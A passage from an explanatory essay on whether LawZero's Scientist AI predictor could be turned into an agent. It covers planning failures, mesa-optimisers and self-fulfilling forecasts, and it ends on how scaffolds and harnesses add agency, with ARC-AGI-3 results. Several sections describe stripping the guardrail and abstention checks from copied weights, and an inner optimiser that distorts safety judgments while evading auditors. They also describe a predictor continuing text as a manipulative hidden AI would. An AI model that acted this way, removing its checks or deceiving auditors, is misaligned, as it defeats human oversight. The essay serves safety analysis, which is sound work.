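The number of queries matters to anyone who wants to prevent a conversion. A company that runs the Predictor on its own servers might notice a customer sending 10,000 similar questions in a few minutes and could set a limit. It would have much more trouble noticing 20 questions about plans written by another system, because they would look like ordinary use.

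### A quick conversion and a safe one

Bengio agrees that the basic conversion is simple. In the April 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he said that once you have an honest predictor, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". When Wiblin raised the critics' objection that this makes conversion too easy, Bengio confirmed that LawZero plans to do much the same thing and relies on its modified training to keep the result safe.

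Bengio's main worry is a policy trained separately from its guardrail. If the policy is much more capable, it may find proposals that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. He would therefore use one network to answer questions about both which action to take and the probability of harm. Its developers would train it not to favour actions for which its harm estimates are unreliable. The system would also give a confidence level for each answer, so that the scaffold could reject a plan when the estimate was too uncertain.

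An agent built on Scientist AI would be expensive, because it would need a network and a training run about as large as those of the leading models. Bengio told Wiblin that a guardrail may need less computing power than the agent it checks, because it specialises in predicting harm. He said LawZero alone could not pay for the agent and would need funding from companies, governments or philanthropists.

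Someone who has the weights of a finished Predictor and doesn't want these protections can write the loop in an afternoon, and then needs only enough compute to run the queries.

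## Where planning on a passive predictor fails

A planning loop may take an afternoon to write, but it will choose bad plans if its model mispredicts the effects of actions. The robot planners that worked, such as V-JEPA 2's, carried out short tasks using models trained on recordings of both movements and their results. A model trained on records of other people's decisions can forecast very well and still lead a planner to choose bad plans. Searching through thousands of plans also tends to select those whose results the model overestimates most.

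### Observation and intervention

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 days of records at a dam. Storms upstream brought heavy inflow on 200 of those days. The operators could see the storms coming on a gauge, but nobody recorded its readings, so the model has data only on the gate positions and the floods.

| | Gate open | Gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| Storm days | 180 days, 54 floods (30%) | 20 days, 10 floods (50%) |
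| Other days | 80 days, no floods | 720 days, no floods |
| All days | 260 days, 54 floods (21%) | 740 days, 10 floods (1.4%) |

Opening the gate makes a flood less likely on storm days and has no effect on other days. But the model has access only to the bottom row, and it predicts a 21% chance of a flood when the gate is open and 1.4% when it is shut. Both figures are correct for someone watching the operators, because an open gate is a sign that they have seen a storm coming.

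The model's predictions are wrong for someone deciding what to do. If a planner opened the gate every day, 30% of storm days would bring a flood, which is 6% of all days. If it kept the gate shut, floods would occur on 10% of all days. In the usual notation, P(flood | open) is 0.21 but P(flood | do(open)) is 0.06, where "do" marks an action imposed from outside. A planner that relied on the model would keep the gate shut, and floods would occur on 10% of days, compared with 6.4% under the operators whose records the model learned from.

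The storm is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the result. Adding the gauge readings would help, but more records of the same kind would not, because the proportions would stay the same.

Models trained on video have a related problem. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that video shows what happened but often not which action caused it. According to *CLAW* (2026), video models learn how changes look but not which changes the environment permits, and they probably need to interact with the environment to learn this.

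How much interaction is needed depends on the task. V-JEPA 2 needed little, probably in part because the camera captured most of what the human operator was reacting to. At the dam, choosing the gate's position at random would remove its correlation with the storms. But distinguishing a 6% flood risk from a 10% risk by the usual statistical standards would take about 700 days with the gate open and 700 with it shut, and the town would flood more than 100 times during the trial.

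### Delusions in sequence models

A system can also reach false conclusions by treating its own choices as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and studies it in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series of actions and results.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model must then choose a box without being told where the prize is. Whichever box it picks, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box always held one in the records. The true chance is one half. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer, since choosing a box at random gives no evidence about where the prize is.

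The mistake can persist through many rounds of feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When a model of this expert counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on an inferior arm in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the third arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times.

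Losing did not correct the model because its own choices outweighed the losses. Each time it chose the third arm, it took the choice as 6-to-1 evidence that the third arm was better than any other given arm, because that was how the expert behaved. A round without a payout was only 3-to-1 evidence against the third arm, so the odds in its favour doubled with every loss. When the model treated its choices as interventions, only the payouts counted as evidence, and in all three runs it chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

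Ortega and colleagues add that asking which actions usually precede success can fail for the same reason. The dam records show a similar effect. The gate was shut on 730 of the 936 days without a flood, so a program that copied what operators did on those days would usually keep it shut. Anyone who asks the Explainer how people reached a goal and then copies the answer runs the same risk.

Both problems shrink when the model has the information the expert had. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical domains because the observations reveal most of the relevant information.

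### How search finds the model's errors

Even a model that understands interventions will make some random errors, and a planner that picks the highest score will tend to pick a plan with a large error in its favour. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worthless, with a true value of 0, and the model scores each one with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single error falls below 3.2 with probability 0.99931. The chance that all 1,000 do is

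0.99931¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The best-looking plan will therefore typically look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With ten plans the gap would be about 1.5, and with a million about 4.8.

The illusion grows slowly as the planner compares more plans, and search can still succeed if some plans really are better than others. Errors do more damage when they are much larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the true values of 1,000 plans have a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1 for 990 familiar plans, but 3 for the ten unfamiliar ones. The best-looking familiar plan will appear to be worth about 3.2, which is close to its true value. The best-looking unfamiliar plan will appear to be worth about 4.9, so the planner will usually choose it, even though its true value will average only about 0.5.

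*Skill-JEPA* (2026) describes one way that planning on a passive predictor can fail in robotics. A planner's first guesses can differ from the actions in the training data, and the more they differ, the larger the predictor's error can be.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that if the available policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or treats them all as equal. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies does not avoid this. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions. It also counts even tiny differences in value, so it does not establish that the mistakes will matter.

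### Experiments and remedies

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps when the training data cover few actions. They trained small video models on tasks such as pushing a block across a table, and varied how often the recordings departed from a default action. They scored choices by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random action.

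Comparing 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret from 0.45 to 0.30 when 5% of the recordings showed other actions. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed about the same, at 0.75 and 0.77. The standard model produced more realistic videos than the researchers' corrected method but made worse decisions, with about three times the regret.

More search was mostly wasted in the second case but did not make the decisions much worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) also gives a reason not to exaggerate the danger of search. Every planner tested predicted about 2 points more reward than it received, largely because of how the long-term value estimate was trained. A hybrid planner that used gradients as well as random samples did not overestimate reward more than planners that only sampled.

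The standard remedy is to penalise uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that runs each plan through several models, averages their predictions, and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the plan's score. A plan that only one model predicts will go well then scores badly. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and a penalty on disagreement won't catch it.

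Such penalties have had mixed results. In Kim and colleagues' tests with 5% coverage, a rule that penalised variable predictions had an average regret of 0.28, compared with 0.26 for the standard model without a penalty. A version that used ten models, and so needed more compute, reached 0.24.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found that penalising disagreement between models could even be harmful. In a simulation where a robot with a laser distance sensor had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles, the penalty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The models disagreed most where readings were ambiguous or data were scarce, and these places were largely unrelated to where the obstacles were. The penalty pushed the robot into predictable areas, including narrow corridors where it was more likely to hit something.

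Penalties tied directly to collisions worked much better with the same world model and planner. A penalty for low predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut the collision rate to 1%, and a small classifier trained on past collisions cut it to 14%. Wang limits his conclusion to settings where the robot cannot observe everything and costs change abruptly, and reports that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in simpler environments.

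### Long plans

When a model predicts one step at a time, each prediction starts from the last one, so errors can accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, a ten-step forecast has a 90% chance of avoiding one, but a 100-step forecast has only a 37% chance. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% per step would raise the 100-step forecast's chance to 90%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead a planner can safely look in the worst case. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, over all situations and actions. Let ε be the largest mistake in ranking two policies that a designer will accept, measured in units of the maximum reward for one step. Mistakes larger than ε, by both the model's reckoning and reality's, are impossible if the planner looks no further ahead than

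H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps. With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A single badly predicted action anywhere sets the value of δ, so planners can often look further ahead than this without trouble.

Planning again after every action also helps, because a new observation replaces the accumulated error. It cannot help if the first action was irreversible.

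The Predictor could avoid step-by-step errors by answering a direct question about the final result, but it would then have to detect very small differences. Suppose funding a laboratory this year raises the chance of a cure within ten years from 5.0% to 5.1%. If the Predictor's two estimates have independent errors of about one percentage point, it will rank the options wrongly 47% of the time. Errors that affect both estimates equally would cancel, so the comparison might be more reliable in practice.

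Search would also take more computation with the Predictor if each answer averaged over several explanations. With 20 explanations of five statements each, a search with 10,000 queries would need a million evaluations. This would deter someone with little money, but less so as computing got cheaper.

### Why a better predictor is easier to convert

LawZero is trying to remove the weaknesses that make passive models hard to plan with. Its Predictor's theories of the world are causal models, and Bengio and colleagues cite Ortega and colleagues when explaining how it should handle interventions. They require the Predictor to treat the system's published answers as interventions, which can change its predictions about the future but not its beliefs about the past. A Predictor that applied the same rule to every action would avoid the mistake with the two boxes.

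Causal training cannot supply facts that the data leave open, but broad knowledge may settle many of them. Suppose there are two possible explanations for the dam records. Either opening the gate causes floods, or hidden storms cause them and also lead operators to open the gate. If the Predictor assigns the first explanation weight w, the predicted risk is 0.21w + 0.06(1 − w) with the gate open and 0.014w + 0.10(1 − w) with it shut, so opening the gate is better when w is below about 17%. The dam's own records cannot separate the two explanations, but engineering textbooks, weather reports and records from other dams would all provide evidence for the storms. The planner could then make the right choice without a new experiment.

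LawZero could not make conversion harder by leaving out this ability, because the Guardrail depends on it. Releasing an answer is an intervention, and the Guardrail has to predict whether it would cause harm.

Good calibration would also make the planner less likely to choose overrated plans. A Bayesian estimate gives less weight to less reliable evidence. In the example with ten unfamiliar plans, it would shrink their scores to a tenth, so the best of them would score about 0.5 instead of 4.9. The familiar plans would keep almost their full scores, and the planner would choose one worth about 3.2. With exact posterior estimates and a sound prior, the best-looking plan is on average as good as it looks, however many plans the planner compares.

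The real Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and search could find its remaining errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that confident mistakes become rare with enough training, but their argument applies to the mix of questions the system receives in use. A planner would send a different mix, concentrated on plans with unusually high scores. Someone with the weights could partly correct this by training the Predictor further on that kind of question. When Kim and colleagues gave extra weight to the actions their planner chose, regret with 5% coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.14.

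Wang's experiments are evidence that a more accurate model doesn't always lead to better planning. One of his models had about half the prediction error of another, but the planner performed about equally well with both. The planner did become safer when Wang used a classifier to estimate the probability of a collision directly, which the Predictor can also do. Accuracy about the outcomes that matter to a decision helps a planner more than average accuracy about everything, and an operator could ask the Predictor about those outcomes specifically.

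### Abstention

A system that declines to answer when it is uncertain would limit a planner too. New plans often have the least evidence behind them, so the planner might be left with only familiar options. Kim and colleagues' method tests whether the data support each decision. It approved 37% of decisions when a quarter of the recordings departed from the default action, but only 4% when 0.5% did. The approved decisions were much better than the rest, but a business that could automate only 4% of its decisions would gain little.

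In Scientist AI, however, Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor itself always returns a probability. The check that makes the system abstain is in the scaffold, so someone with a copy of the weights could run the Predictor without it.

Removing the check would not make the uncertain answers more accurate. The planner would then attempt more and fail more often, which might discourage a careful business. It would be less likely to discourage someone who could try many times or who expected other people to bear the consequences of failure.

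A converter could also use the uncertainty estimates to decide which experiments to run. When Kim and colleagues collected 300 new recordings of the actions missing from their data, regret fell from 0.73 to about 0.3, whereas 300 more recordings of the usual behaviour reduced it only to 0.38. An online shop could run such tests on its customers in a few days, but testing a flood policy could take years and do serious damage.

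## Whether goals can form inside a model trained only to predict

Goals that arose in training could distort a predictor's answers even if nobody connected it to a planner. Training could produce a network that internally searches for ways to reach some outcome. The network could also pick up the goals of the people whose words and actions it learns to predict. Finally, a published forecast can change the event it describes. Several different forecasts could then each turn out accurate if published, and something other than accuracy would have to determine which one the model gives.

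### An optimiser inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser in the paper's terms. Nobody chooses the objective of the network's search, unlike the training objective, which the developers choose.

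The objective a network is trained on and the objective it learns can agree throughout training and differ afterwards. In the paper's example, a network learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might go to another red object instead.

Something similar could happen with a predictor. Suppose one network reports its best estimate of flood risk, while another would bias its answers whenever doing so made later floods easier to predict. On a fixed set of old records, the two could give identical answers, because no answer can change a flood that has already happened. Under LawZero's ban on training from consequences, nothing rewards the second network, but the loss on those records does not penalise it either. Because the Predictor has no memory between queries, it could behave differently in use only if the queries differed from those in training,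 for example by mentioning later dates.

Whether training produces an inner search depends partly on how varied the task is. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. The total applied to each situation is

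(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With four kinds of situation, the best value of x is 2, which gives 251 bits, compared with 250 for a network that does no search. With 40 kinds, the best value is 20, which gives 35 bits instead of 25. An inner search therefore improves the total by only 0.4% in the narrow task, but by 40% in the varied one.

A predictor that answers questions about everything has about as varied a task as possible, which favours search. Pressure toward simple solutions also favours search, because a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Limits on computing time discourage search, since it takes longer than applying a ready-made rule. A lack of memory also discourages it, because the network can't save intermediate results. The Predictor is stateless, so it should be less likely to develop search.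 Its Explainer gives it extra steps of reasoning, but those steps are statements that people can read.

However, an inner search need not aim at anything in the outside world. A predictor might search through possible causes of a flood for the one that best explains the records. That search has an objective, but it is not goal-directed in LawZero's sense. The argument from varied tasks makes some kind of inner search plausible, but it gives much less reason to expect a search for ways to reduce floods, gain computing power or bring about any other state of the world. The 2019 paper also focused on networks trained by reward, and it stated that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

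In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that predictors are the easiest systems they know of to train without a mismatched inner objective, because prediction is a simple objective. But they also say that a successful language model could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent that pursues accuracy over the long run, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. Knowing only that developers trained a model on prediction is not enough to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. They think that training on text is fairly unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and they hope that tools for examining a network's internals can address the remaining risk.

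Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser could exist in the Predictor's weights, giving coherent explanations while distorting its safety judgments. They argue that the optimiser's aims would either appear in the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find them, or that hiding them would require a coordinated set of false answers, which would raise the training loss. Auditing the statements offers little protection against an optimiser that works through representations the network never puts into words. A few dozen false answers, as in the example of the forty-step plan, would barely raise the loss.

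### Goals copied from people

A model has to represent goals to predict people well. Someone who knows that a dam operator wants to keep the town dry can predict what he will do in many situations, including some that have never occurred. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about how people pursue goals could reuse the same machinery to pursue one. They add that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, including motives for choosing one option over another. Developers could reduce this risk by excluding data about people from training, but LawZero wants the Predictor to forecast what people and other agents will do.

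Researchers could test whether a model has a goal or only represents someone else's. They could tell the model that the operator wants to flood the town. If it now predicts that he will keep the gate shut before a storm, the goal it represents depends on the description of the operator. If the model had its own goal, that goal should also affect its answers to questions that involve no such person, such as the chance of rain.

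This distinction is hard to maintain for ordinary language models, because what they say to users is itself a prediction of what a speaker would say. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added a line presenting the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. The model's knowledge of the subject was the same in both cases, but the added line changed what kind of document it was continuing.

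*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that an accurate model may predict that another AI wrote the text it has to continue, and then continue it as that AI would. Asking for something very impressive makes this more likely. Suppose a prompt describes a brilliant research paper that appeared this year, and the model assigns a probability of one in ten million that people wrote such a paper and one in a million that a hidden AI did. If those are the only explanations, the probability that the AI is the author is 10/11, or about 91%. A model with no goals of its own would then usually produce what the AI would have written, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore recommends asking only for predictions of what people would write in a world without such AIs.

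LawZero rewrites text as records of who said what, a method it calls contextualization, to keep the Predictor from learning to continue human text. It cites an Anthropic finding that training AI systems on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to behave that way. If the Predictor inferred that a hidden AI had written a document, it would report a higher probability for that statement instead of writing in the AI's voice. Bengio and colleagues argue that this inference would also make the system more cautious, because a hidden malicious agent would raise the predicted risk of harm.

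This protection depends on the kind of question people ask. LawZero claims that the Predictor can still do next-word prediction. If so, a scaffold could use it to generate, word by word, what a particular person or AI would write, and send that text to users. The output could then contain threats and lies again, even though the weights had not changed.

Some robotics systems combine prediction and imitation from the start. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes "world-action models", which predict future observations and actions together, and says they blur the line between predicting the world and generating actions. If a robot carries out the actions its model predicts a demonstrator would take, it will pursue the demonstrator's goals even without a cost module or a planner.

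### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor without an inner optimiser or any imitated goals can still influence events when people read its forecasts. Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" describes a company whose prediction machine affects the events it predicts.

Suppose a well-known forecasting system publishes the probability that customers of a bank will rush to withdraw their money this week. If it publishes a figure below 30%, few customers react, and the chance of a run is 5%. If it publishes 30% or more, many customers move their money as a precaution, and the chance of a run rises to 80%. Forecasts of 5% and 80% would therefore both be correct. A forecast of 20% would be too high, because the risk would be only 5%, and a forecast of 50% would be too low, because it would raise the risk to 80%.

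Calibration, the requirement that events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time, therefore cannot settle which forecast to publish. Choosing the one with the smaller expected error after publication would break the tie, but this amounts to a preference for predictable events. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the expected error is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.50 for the 80% forecast, so the rule happens to favour the forecast that makes a run unlikely. If a high forecast instead made a run 99% likely, its expected error would fall to about 0.06, and a forecaster following the same rule would publish it and cause the run.

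*Conditioning Predictive Models* relies on predictors being myopic, meaning that they always give the best available prediction, even if a worse one would make later predictions easier. A myopic system would not mislead the bank's customers this week to reduce its errors next month. Myopia does not determine whether the system predicts 5% or 80%, because each is the best available prediction once the system has published it.

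A rule for choosing the forecast would affect outcomes even if it ignored them. The system might start with a draft forecast, estimate what would happen if it published that figure, and repeat with the new estimate until the number stopped changing. A draft of 10% would end at 5%, and a draft of 40% would end at 80%. Whoever chose the starting point would decide, perhaps without realising it, whether a run on the bank was likely. A deliberate choice between the two figures has to rest on a preference about something besides accuracy, such as protecting the bank's customers.

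LawZero separates the prediction from this choice. The Predictor can say that the chance of a run is 5% if the system publishes 5%, and 80% if it publishes 80%. These are answers to two different questions, and both have a definite value. Bengio and colleagues then require a published forecast q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(the system publishes q)),

where y is the statement that a run occurs. In other words, q must still be the Predictor's estimate after it takes the effect of publication into account. If several values satisfy this condition, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is to choose the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. If the designers have listed bank runs as a harm, the system publishes 5%.

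Sometimes no value satisfies the condition. Suppose regulators will step in if the forecast is 50% or more, which reduces the chance of a run to 10%, but will otherwise do nothing, which leaves the chance at 70%. Every possible forecast is then wrong. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish the figure that comes closest to satisfying the condition, which here is just under 50%. That forecast would still be about 20 percentage points too low, and because regulators would not act on it, the most accurate forecast available would lead to the higher risk of a run.

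The scaffold could publish nothing. If the chance of a run is 6% when it stays silent, publishing a forecast of 80% would raise the log-odds of a run by about 4.1, and the Guardrail would block the forecast at any reasonable threshold. But if the system normally publishes a forecast every Monday, customers might take its silence as bad news. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that when withholding an answer is itself risky, designers will have to work out the threshold separately.

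Putting the choice in the scaffold makes the preference visible, but people still have to decide which outcome to prefer. A regulator would probably prefer 5%. A trader with a copy of the system and a bet against the bank could change the criterion and publish 80%. He would not need to falsify the forecast, and anyone who later checked its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### Planning in networks without a planner

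Researchers have found signs that neural networks can learn to plan without a built-in planner. They usually train a small decoder to read a feature, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's usual tree search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. They found that it represented moves it would make later in the game, and that interfering with those representations made it less likely to find the right first move.

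Thomas Bush and colleagues reported similar evidence in 2025 from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A badly placed box can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead is useful. The researchers could read the routes along which the network would later push the boxes from its internal representations, and they could change what it did by changing those representations.

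The absence of a planner from a system's design is therefore weak evidence that its weights do no planning. Using a trained decoder to read a network has limits, however. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers typically choose in advance which features to look for and train the decoder to find them. It can then be unclear whether the structure they find belongs to the network, the decoder, or both.

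Neither experiment settles what would happen in a pure predictor, because both networks had training that favoured success at a game. Leela's network learned from games the program played against itself, and the Sokoban network learned by receiving rewards for solving puzzles. A network trained only to predict the moves in human games might also learn to look ahead, because a strong player's next move often depends on what follows it. But looking ahead would then help it predict the player's move rather than win. Researchers could test this by checking whether the network switches to predicting bad moves when the record describes a player who is trying to lose.

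Discovering internal planning in the Predictor would not be enough to show implicit agency, because the Predictor is supposed to forecast other agents' plans. Researchers would also have to find out whose goal the planning served, and whether it affected answers that should not depend on that goal.

### Why agents need world models but world models need not be agents

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. By this they mean that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to actions.

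The proof reconstructs the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a release of 5 units floods a campsite. The agent's goal is to repeat the release 100 times and see either at most k floods or more than k, and its first action must indicate which it is attempting. Suppose it attempts "more than k" whenever k is 29 or less, and "at most k" whenever k is 30 or more. The observer can infer from these choices that the chance of a flood is about 30%, without looking inside the agent or watching a release.

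Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem limits how far the reconstructed probability can be from the true one. Let P be the true probability and n the largest number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its maximum failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

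With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound is about the same for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that can handle 1,001 sub-goals. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if its performance guarantee extends to very long tasks. That model may still be inaccurate about rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.3 but large for a probability of 0.001.

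The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be perfect for goals that must be achieved in the next step and still reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The original proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends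 the result to agents that observe only part of that state.

The theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent's goals and policy. It does not show the converse, that a sufficiently good world model must be an agent. Planning combines a world model with a goal to produce a policy, and the world model alone does not supply the goal. The same model is compatible with every goal, as the example of the reservoir operator and the saboteur showed.

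Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined goal without further experience of the environment. They add that their theorem proves only that an agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers who found a detailed model of rivers, markets and people inside the Predictor would confirm that it had learned to predict, but they would need separate evidence, such as answers that consistently leaned toward one outcome, to conclude that it had acquired a goal.

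## What the weights hold and what the surrounding system adds

The scaffold around a trained network can provide much of what makes a system behave like an agent and much of what keeps it safe. If someone copied the network without the scaffold, the copy would keep only some of Scientist AI's protections.

### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* takes its name from Descartes' division between mind and body. The cut is the boundary between the trained core and the code around it, which the paper calls the runtime.

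Suppose a company builds an agent from a language model to run a dam. The runtime writes a prompt with the goal, a list of tools and the latest gauge readings. The model outputs some reasoning and a command, such as "open gate 2 by 5 units". The runtime checks that the command is allowed, sends it to the gate, and adds the new water level to the next prompt. This repeats until a stopping rule applies. The model chooses the command, but programmers decided which tools exist, what counts as success, when to stop and how to recover if the gate jams.

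A model trained on text can fill this role because much of what people write describes how they control things. A repair manual, for example, contains procedures that engineers worked out through years of trial and error, so a model that predicts such manuals well has learned a good deal about how to act. The same would be true of the Predictor, because contextualization would label the manual as something its author wrote but leave the procedures in the data.

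Text is also a narrow channel between the core and the runtime. If the runtime leaves the gate's last position out of the prompt, the model has to predict it from the remaining text. In animal brains, dense connections link prediction, memory and movement, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes prediction there as a byproduct of controlling the body. Developers of language-model agents instead train a predictor first and add control afterwards.

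The paper arranges designs by how much control lies outside the model. Bounded services such as Bengio's Scientist AI leave nearly all of it to people and code, while integrated agents learn most of it. LeCun's 2022 design is an integrated agent, because he wants learned models to support planning and control at several levels. But the system's goals and guardrails would sit in a cost module separate from the world model. Someone with a copy of the whole system could replace the hard-wired costs and retrain only the critic that predicts them, so LeCun's guardrails might be about as easy to remove as Bengio's.

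Control can also move from the code into the weights. When developers reward a model for finishing long tasks with tools, it can learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. The runtime code may look the same but control fewer of these decisions. According to the paper, this shift will probably continue unless developers deliberately resist it, and limits on a model's tools cannot make up for a learned policy that finds ways around them. LawZero's ban on training from consequences is one way to resist the shift, because it leaves these decisions in code that people can read.

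### One model with two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* directly measures how much a scaffold can add. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same levels.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the scaffolds around a model. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

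The lower score came from the Standard harness, a minimal interface that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra's notes tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

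The two published scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference to the score with the Standard harness but only about three points' difference with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also reduced the cost of the test at maximum effort from $26,098 to $17,332.

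Some of the news coverage mixed up the effects of the model and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run with the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scores 62.7%. The new model accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap, and the rest came with the change of harness and effort setting.

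OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness and 38.3% after engineers changed how it kept its memory. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same thing.

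### What carries over to a pure predictor

Astra was already an agent before ARC Prize chose a harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and advertises it as the best computer-use model in the world. OpenAI also trains its models to retain their private reasoning throughout a task. The Provider Adapter therefore gave Astra working conditions like those it was trained in.

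The comparison shows how much the right scaffold can add to a model that has learned to act. A pure predictor might gain much less from the same software, because it would have had no practice writing notes for later use, deciding when it had explored enough, or abandoning a failing plan. Programmers could write rules for these decisions, but the rules would probably handle fewer situations than a trained agent can.

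The result is more informative about memory, which was the main difference between the two harnesses. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but a scaffold could store its answers and the Explainer's statements and supply them with the next query. If memory helped a converted Predictor even half as much as it helped Astra, the Predictor's lack of memory would be a weak obstacle to anyone who controlled the scaffold.

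Writing the scaffold may not take much skill either. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setting called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code in a sandbox. For each game, Astra built its own tools, including models of the game, search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. A Predictor that returns only probabilities could not write such programs by itself, but someone converting it into an agent could ask a coding model to write the planner.

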